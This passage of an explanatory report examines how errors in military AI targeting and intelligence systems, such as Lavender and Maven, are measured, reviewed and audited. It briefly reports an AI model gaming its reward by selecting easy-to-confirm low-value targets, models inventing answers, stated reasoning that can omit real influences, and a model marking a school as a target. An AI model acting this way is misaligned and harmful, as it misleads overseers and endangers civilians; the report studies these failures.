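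But models from different families may make the same errors. They share much of their training text, and if both receive the file without the correction, neither can find the mistake about the cranes. Jensen and colleagues' results show how much the overlap can depend on the subject. Of the 28 pairs among their eight models, 27 gave significantly different answers on escalation, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was the same. Those answers were choices rather than errors, but they are a reason not to treat agreement between two developers' models as two independent opinions. An office should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the drafting model actually made. A checker that finds 80% of the errors testers insert may find only half of the real ones, which would leave ten of the 20 in place.

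The last check is to ask questions whose answers are not in the file, such as which brigade owns the vehicles at Depot 14. The model should reply that the file does not identify one. Kane and Chaudhry cite an older benchmark, HalluLens, on which models invented answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. The testers should mix in questions whose answers are in the file, so that a model can't do well by always declining to answer. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) sorts results by whether a question had an answer and whether the model gave one. Here is a hypothetical result for 200 questions.

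| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the file** | 92 (88 correct) | 8 |
| **No answer in the file** | 6 | 94 |

This model invents an answer to 6% of the unanswerable questions and declines to answer 8% of the answerable ones. How much the inventions matter depends on how often officers ask unanswerable questions. If half of their questions are unanswerable, as in the test, about 6% of the answers they receive are invented. If nine in ten are unanswerable, the share rises to about 37%. The share of invented answers may well be high in warning work, where the files contain little and the questions are urgent. The office has to repeat the test with every new version of the model, and with new questions, because the developer may have seen the old ones.

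## Giving human reviewers a real chance to catch errors

Most checks on a draft, a detection or a target list end with a person who accepts or rejects the machine's output. Armed forces often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person approves every strike. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on what evidence they see, how much time they have and what happens to them if they say no.

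### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a school misidentified as a naval base. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the software raised no alarm, as some Maven users may have done before the strike on Minab.

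The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. Training that only teaches people to distrust machines could cause more errors like this one, and in a warning office it would raise the miss rate.

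Commentators sometimes use "automation bias" for any human error that involves AI. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) applies the term to the false report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship, an error discovered when American military aircraft were already in the air. But the public account leaves out how the analyst used AI and how the mistake was found. The analyst may have ignored warning signs, or the output may have looked sound even to a careful reader.

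### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some of these features partly or fully hidden.

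After a cadet answered, a "team member" usually offered advice, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, the cadet got no advice and could not change the answer.

The comparison group came from an identical experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

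| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

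Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The model estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and their 95% intervals do not overlap (4.4–12.1% for the cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while this made little difference to the public.

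The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of rounds, so there were about 519 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, so the 44% figure for rejected advice is a poor estimate of algorithm aversion.

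In practice, the public scored 52% on a choice between two answers, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Some of what the experiment measured as bias may therefore have been a sensible response to a task they could not do.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains the difference between the groups but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, they took the survey three years later than the public, and they had not yet served as officers. No lives depended on their answers, and no superior was demanding more targets. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only when they received advice.

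The advice in the cadet study was wrong about half the time, which is the study's biggest difference from real work. A targeting system that is right nine times out of ten gives its users much less reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from relying too much on a machine when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who have seen hundreds of correct target nominations may therefore be easier to mislead than the cadets were.

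*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that people in an experiment at the Wharton business school followed a wrong AI assistant about three quarters of the time. Military training can't explain most of the gap between this rate and the cadets' 8%, because the public in the aircraft task followed wrong advice only about 18% of the time. The task and the way the advice appears evidently matter a great deal. A 30-second limit in the Wharton experiment roughly tripled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer. If three quarters was the rate without the limit, tripling the odds would raise it to 90%.

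### The Lavender reports

The most detailed public account of quick human reviews in a war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has reproduced most of the text.

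According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people to give almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members and searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on such labels will tend to give high scores to other people who communicate like civil defence workers.

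The sources said Lavender was at first only an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining why it had selected people or looking at the raw intelligence. Four sources said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, a number that a senior officer called B. described as the peak.

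B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings have no women. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". The sources said the air force then bombed many of the suspects at home, usually at night, when their families were there.

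The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a public explanation (IDF, 2024; last updated in October 2026), they describe Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. They state that an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

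That last denial is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and said that staff then set a threshold. He did say that people make the final decisions, and his example came from 2021.

The rest of the dispute arises partly because the military describes what its procedures require, while B. describes what he did. Both descriptions could be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the number of targets makes thorough human analysis of each one less likely. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

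Kahn and colleagues disagree with Abraham about the 20 seconds. In a footnote, they write that the early reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, which drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. They don't explain in the footnote why B. would be wrong about his own reviews, but B. may not have been typical.

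Abraham's sources also differ on dates. The army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another source said the list of people tracked to their homes grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 received a 20-second review, and nobody has published how many were killed.

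### What a 10% error means for 37,000 people

If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. That is a false alarm rate of only about 0.16% among the Gaza residents it should not have marked.

If the staff checked a sample of 300 people and found 30 errors, Wilson's formula gives an error rate of about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. A larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as an error. If they defined "affiliated with Hamas" as loosely as the team that trained the model, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

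The error also changes with the threshold. B. said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers lowered the threshold for attack because their superiors were demanding more targets. He also said that broader definitions of an operative included police officers and civil defence staff. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the error.

| Score | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error |
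|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or higher | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 to 79 | 17,000 | 6,800 | 40% |
| **Both groups** | **37,000** | **8,800** | **24%** |

A sample from the first group would correctly show a 10% error rate. After the threshold falls to 70, the error rate is 24% for the whole list and 40% for the people just added. The published accounts do not give the threshold at which staff drew the real sample.

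A change in the population can have the same effect even if the threshold does not change. Suppose the list contains 33,300 militants and 3,700 other people. If half of the militants die or stop using phones that the army can track, and all the non-militants remain, the share of non-militants on the list rises from 10% to 18%. War can also change how ordinary people behave. According to Abraham, a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, proposes a similar machine and lists frequent changes of phone and address as signs of a militant. The book does not name Lavender, but any system that used those signs would find them almost everywhere in a war that drives most people from their homes.

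### How long reviews take and how much they catch

Completing 37,000 reviews takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 37,000 hours at one hour each. A hundred officers working ten hours a day could finish the 20-second reviews in about two hours, ten-minute reviews in just over six days, and the one-hour reviews in 37 days.

B. said he did dozens of reviews a day. At 20 seconds each, even 90 reviews would take only half an hour, so he might have had time for longer checks, depending on his other duties.

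A longer check helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could reveal the error. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. An officer who only listens for a male voice can't catch this error, whether he listens for 20 seconds or an hour. He would need a recording of the suspect's voice, or recent evidence of who was carrying the phone.

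Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares two hypothetical review teams. The first catches 20% of the errors and also rejects 1% of the valid targets. The second is more sceptical, so it catches 80% of the errors but rejects 5% of the valid targets.

| | Catches 20% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Errors approved | 80 | 20 |
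| Valid targets rejected | 9 | 45 |
| All targets approved | 971 | 875 |
| Errors among approved targets | 8.2% | 2.3% |

The share of errors caught doesn't measure skill on its own. A reviewer who rejected one nomination in five at random would also catch about 20 errors, but would reject about 180 valid targets. Even the better team would approve more errors than the weaker one if it reviewed five times as many nominations.

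### A formality or a closer look

Critics argue that at such speeds human review is only a formality. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares it to operating the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often stopped with an unexplained error message, and operators had to press a key to continue. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing the key, in some cases hundreds of times a day. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator unknowingly repeated an overdose by restarting the machine.

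Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, formal review does harm by making a policy of mass killing look like careful work. The title of a 2026 interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, attributes the harm to Lavender's design, which better reviewers could not fix.

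The case for AI tools is that they do the searching and leave people more time for judgement. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, according to Ynet. B. described his own review as worthless, but he still trusted the statistics more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that current oversight cannot keep up, but calls for allied governments to redesign it and use the same technology to improve it.

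Spending more time on doubtful cases could help reviewers catch more errors in the same number of hours. Suppose the 1,000 nominations include 700 clear cases with 14 errors and 300 doubtful ones with 86, and staff have 100 hours to review them. If they spend six minutes on every case and catch half of the errors, 50 remain. If they instead spend one minute on each clear case, they have nearly 18 minutes for each doubtful one. Catching 20% of the errors in the clear cases and 80% in the doubtful ones would leave about 28.

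Having software separate clear cases from doubtful ones helps reviewers catch errors only if the software correctly identifies the doubtful ones. The Air Force program that reported 90% confidence and was right 25% of the time would have classed most of its mistakes as clear. The command also has to use the time saved to review the doubtful cases, but Abraham's sources describe officers using it to attack more people.

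The Israeli military could test B.'s account by publishing how often its analysts rejected Lavender's nominations and how long each examination took. If 10% of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject only 1%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A high rejection rate would not prove that the reviews were good, since the analysts might have rejected the wrong people, but a rate near zero would be strong evidence that the reviews were failing.

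A stronger test would give officers old cases with known answers. Some officers would work with the software and some without it, at several speeds, and the testers would count the errors they approved and the valid targets they rejected. Damage assessments after strikes could add evidence from actual use. But RUSI notes that, according to Abraham's report, the army had stopped doing these assessments for junior militants. If so, the military may not know how many of its reviews failed.

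### Rules for a useful review

The reviewer should see the raw evidence and record a judgement before seeing the software's score. The aircraft experiment worked this way, which may be one reason so few people followed wrong advice. The evidence has to include anything that counts against the nomination, such as an old date on a record or a second user of a phone.

Every approval should require a written reason that names the evidence. "Matches the profile" is not enough, because it only repeats the model's output. An officer who had to explain how he knew that a phone still belonged to the suspect would realize that a male voice on the line doesn't prove it. Busy reviewers will start pasting in stock phrases, so a supervisor should read a sample of the reasons and look for identical wording. A second signature adds little if the second officer reads only the first officer's summary.

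Planted test cases show whether reviewers are paying attention. The office mixes in nominations it knows are wrong, modelled on real mistakes. It also includes some it knows are valid, to detect algorithm aversion. If a team catches 120 of 200 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 53% and 67%. Twenty cases per reviewer would be too few to rank individuals. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help reviewers notice real ones, as known targets did in the labelling experiment. The software must block every planted case before it can reach a firing unit, even if all the reviewers approve it.

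A cap on cases per hour gives reviewers time to check each case properly. If reviewers need 15 minutes to catch most errors in the planted cases, the cap is four an hour for each reviewer. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would then need just over three days for 1,000 nominations. Cases beyond the cap have to wait, and the software must never approve them by default. Commanders will want to lift the cap when they run short of targets, so someone senior should first have to sign a statement accepting the extra errors. Missile warning can't use such a queue, because the whole decision may take less than 15 minutes. For those warnings, the office has to set the threshold beforehand to limit the number of alarms, and practise the checks until they take seconds.

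Reviewers also need the power to stop a single nomination, and to suspend the whole list if they see a pattern of mistakes. An officer whose superiors press for more targets will rarely use that power, so his career should not depend on how many he approves. A fixed rule can ease some of that pressure. For example, an independent team could thoroughly recheck 100 randomly chosen approvals each week and suspend the list if ten or more are wrong. Each weekly check would suspend a list with a 15% error rate about 94% of the time, but one with a 5% error rate only about 3% of the time. The team has to recheck the approvals before the strikes, while mistakes can still be corrected.

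## Tracing errors through the chain and measuring them in use

A weekly recheck of approvals measures how often one team lets a mistake through. Each nomination that reaches the team already depends on a database entry, a detection, a ranking and often a written summary, and an error in any of them can lead to a wrong strike.

### Five steps at 95%

Suppose a nomination goes through five steps and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all five steps are right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). For all five to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

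Real steps often fail on the same cases. A blurred photograph can mislead the detector, the vehicle-identification program and the analyst who describes the vehicle. If five steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 77% of the time. It would be right 95% of the time if all five steps failed on the same cases, and 75% if no two did. Overlapping errors therefore make the chain more reliable than the 77% figure suggests.

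A series of checks is much less reliable when they all depend on the same record. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, 15 because a database entry is out of date and five because the detector misread an image. Three reviewers in turn compare each image with the database. Each catches 70% of the misread images that reach them but none of the outdated entries, because the database is what they check against. After three reviews, all 15 outdated entries remain, along with an average of 0.1 misread images (5 × 0.3³). A manager who had tested the reviewers only on misread images would expect fewer than one error to remain. The old label on the school at Minab was a shared record of this kind.

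A check against fresh evidence does not rely on the shared record, but it can still fail. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes an experiment in which the research group Vals AI gave current models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to identify military targets. One image showed children on a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of the standard trials.

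### Finding the step that failed

Investigators can trace an error by rerunning the saved software with one input corrected at a time. If a site drops off the target list when they correct its database entry, the error depended on that entry. If it stays, they restore the old entry and correct the detection instead. Sometimes either fault alone would put the site on the list, so they have to correct both to remove it. A chain of five steps has only 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected inputs, and a computer can usually run them all. If the chain includes a language model, it may give a different answer each time, so investigators would have to run each combination repeatedly.

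The office can trace an error only if it has kept the inputs, software versions and settings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs and a readable record of a model's reasoning. The logs are more dependable, because a model generates its stated reasoning in the same way as its answer and can leave out what influenced the result.

### When output comes back as evidence

Suppose a detector marks 100 places as launcher sites, and 67 of them are launcher sites. Busy staff enter all 100 in a database. A year later, developers use the database to label new training images, so the detector learns from its own 33 mistakes. If testers use the same labels, they will count those mistakes as correct detections and report a precision of 100%. To prevent this, each label needs a note of its source, and testers should accept only labels that a person made from other evidence.

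A system can also influence what people look at. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, Maven directs analysts to abnormal or significant activity. Suppose two districts each contain 20 launchers, but old records lead a planning program to give the north 60% of the drone hours and the south 40%. If the drones find launchers in proportion to their hours, they might find 12 in the north and eight in the south. A program that divides the next month's hours according to these finds will repeat the same split, and the data will seem to confirm it every month.

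The gap grows if the program favours the district with more finds more strongly. Allocating hours in proportion to the square of each district's finds would raise the north's share to 69%, then 83%, then 96%, although the districts are identical. Counting finds per drone hour shows that they are the same, as long as both still get enough hours to produce any finds. A planner can ensure this by reserving perhaps a tenth of the hours for places chosen at random.

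Rewards can create a similar loop. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model could learn to select low-value targets that are easy to confirm. Its record of confirmed targets would then improve while it became less useful.

### Why errors in use are hard to count

Unlike testers, who know the right answers, staff using a system often never find out whether it was right. They rarely check the cases it did not flag, so they notice a missed threat only if it causes damage. They do examine some flagged cases, but the people judging whether a strike was a mistake may rely on the same intelligence that led to it.

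Looser rules about whom forces may strike can raise the number of civilians killed and lower the number recorded as civilians. The Intercept (2019) described an example from the American campaign in Somalia against al-Shabaab, an Islamist group fighting the government. The military ruled that people killed in a strike were terrorists because of "circumstantial factors" that it did not explain. One of the dead apparently had no established association with al-Shabaab.

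Outside counts of civilian deaths are much higher than official ones. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged six civilian deaths over the whole campaign as of June 2026, while the monitoring group Airwars listed 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera. The Nation's *Death From Above* reported that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes. AFRICOM replied that al-Shabaab gains from such claims, uses old or doctored footage and coerces residents into making false reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). These are real risks for a count based on local reports, but internal AFRICOM documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) listed at least 18 civilians allegedly killed or wounded in the first half of 2019, a year for which the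 command acknowledged none.

The standard of proof also lowers the official count. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes AFRICOM's review of 10 to 12 reported deaths near the southern town of Jamaame in November 2025. AFRICOM confirmed that it had carried out strikes there, but said the evidence of harm did not reach a "preponderance", meaning more likely than not. This rule is reasonable for deciding one case but poor for estimating a total. If American responsibility were 40% likely in each of ten incidents, the rule would give a count of zero, while the best estimate would be four.

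An inquiry may confirm that a strike killed civilians and still find no error. The Pentagon acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed a Somali woman and child but found that the forces had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). Outsiders now have less information because AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025, as DeCamp reported in *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026).

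### Maven in Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for The Intercept and Airwars published on 18 November 2026, is the only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven. It uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived at an airbase there with the two years after. Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book. The counts below come secondhand from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

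| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths were therefore due to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

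The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. The shares are one in seven, or about nine of 64 strikes, and one in five, or about 31 of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes changed in the same years. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi mentions these changes and the greater use of private contractors.

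Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. AFRICOM counted 35 in 2017, and Airwars counted 64 over the two years up to that December, though the two organisations count differently. Later strike numbers tracked changes of president more closely than the development of Maven. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 under Joe Biden, and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. The number fell under Biden even though the Pentagon kept developing Maven throughout his term.

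An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism linked civilian casualties to the authorisation rules. It covered 884 air operations in four countries, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. It also used Airwars' data, so it is not independent confirmation.

General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded AFRICOM, said in April 2017 that he would keep requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Informed Comment (2018). If his forces kept to that standard, the change in the written rules can't explain more harm per strike, though the freedom to approve strikes without the White House could still explain why there were more strikes.

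The effort put into finding civilian harm may also have changed. Airwars took over the Somalia records from another organisation in spring 2019, and a nine-month review then found significantly more reported harm than before. The review went back to 2007, but witnesses to recent strikes are easier to find.

The greatest obstacle is that the number of strikes Maven assisted is still secret, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article. If Maven assisted a fifth of the later strikes and doubled the risk to civilians in those, from 14% to 28%, the share of the later strikes that harmed civilians would rise only to about 17%, too small a change to detect in 153 strikes. It would be just as hard to detect if Maven had halved the risk.

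The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they don't show that it increased harm either. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply contains no error rate or casualty figures.

Yemen may allow a better comparison with the same kind of data, because Trump also designated parts of it an area of active hostilities in 2017. If American forces did not use Maven there, researchers could compare the change in harm per strike in Yemen with the change in Somalia. A larger increase in Somalia would suggest that Maven contributed to the harm, although the wars differed in other ways.

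### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike can be linked to Maven. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

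A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends, all farm labourers, had been on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

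If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the error came when people treated it as a threat. An accuracy test of the detector would count this case as a success. Better detection may have contributed to the deaths, since a crew that had not noticed the vehicle would not have attacked it. The same ability could also save lives by revealing civilians near a target. An audit therefore has to follow each detection through to the decision and its result.

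Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, so anyone who examined the case earlier would have recorded it as a human error or as no error.

### What a sound audit needs

An auditor has to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases. In a hypothetical month, a system scores 100,000 vehicles and flags 1,000 as threats.

| | Cases | Checked at random | Real threats found | Estimated threats in all cases |
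|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 800 (740–850) |
| **Not flagged** | 99,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 99 (34–290) |

The precision is about 80%, the false alarm rate about 0.2% and the miss rate about 11%. The miss rate is the least certain, with a range of roughly 4% to 27%, because it depends on only three missed threats. If the auditors had checked 200 unflagged vehicles and found no threats, the rest could still have included nearly 1,500, giving a miss rate of up to 65%. At half an hour per check, the 3,200 checks would take one analyst most of a year. Auditors can save time by concentrating their checks on cases just below the threshold, where most missed threats are likely to be, and correcting the totals for the uneven sampling.

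The auditors should judge each case before they see the system's answer, and they need evidence other than what the system used. A sample of strikes has to include those that nobody complained about, because a military that investigates only complaints will learn little about places where survivors have no telephone or are afraid to speak.

Each log entry should record what the system displayed, including the score, the sources and any warnings, and what the user opened, changed and approved. It should also record, as a yes or no, whether AI contributed to the nomination, which is missing from the Somalia data. Investigators can then distinguish a wrong recommendation that the officer accepted from a correct one that the officer overruled.

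A 5% error rate means little unless we know how often people make the same error unaided. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a test system that would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system should also simulate degraded networks and hostile inputs. A fair comparison would randomly assign the same kinds of cases to each group. To reliably detect a fall in errors from 10% to 5%, the testers would need about 430 cases in each group. They can use old cases, or run the software alongside working staff who can't see its output, so that nobody is attacked because of the test.

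Finally, someone outside the command has to see the results. Cleared auditors could examine the full data and publish only the number of cases checked and the overall error rates, perhaps after a delay. They would withhold details such as a detector's failures in snow, since commanders can reasonably object that an enemy would exploit them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, notes that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

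### The rules in force

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomy in warfare. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. These weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and tested under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts. Most fully autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The Pentagon's testing office must set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

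The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A decision-support system recommends a target and a separate aircraft or gun attacks it, so the directive covers at most the weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as a person makes the final decision. They want the directive to cover decision-support systems and to require a named person accountable for each attack that uses them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive also binds only the Defense Department, which leaves out the CIA.

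The Pentagon's general AI principles apply to decision-support systems and call for testing throughout a system's life, but the office that promotes them is understaffed. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. At that time the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI, and 29 of the 64 planned measures were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

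Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) required the Pentagon to form an assessment team by 1 June 2026. The team must finish a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing and security by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon must use that framework to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must, among other conditions, have at least 500 users a year and support military operations or other departmental work. Maven has more than 100,000 users and would almost certainly qualify.

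As Kane and Chaudhry reported, the Pentagon missed the team's deadline, and no later announcement of the team has been found. Even if the Pentagon meets the remaining deadlines, the law requires it to inform only congressional committees, through briefings and, for three years after the team ends in 2030, annual reports. The law does not explicitly require anyone to count errors in operations or publish the results.

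Other parts of the same act require each intelligence agency to track how effective, safe and lawful its AI systems are, according to Lawfare. That should include the detectors run by NGA. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate proposed Senate bill that would make companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more report security incidents within 72 hours and worrying model behaviour within seven days. The bill concerns what suppliers know about their models rather than what happens after a strike.

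International talks have the same gap as the American directive. In November 2026 governments met at the United Nations to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition under discussion applies only when a single system both selects and strikes a target, so a treaty based on it would not cover Maven, according to Bot Mutiny.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, applies whatever software an army uses. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Article 36 requires states to review whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be lawful. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it, and states can disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon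 to treat such software as one and make the legal review mandatory.
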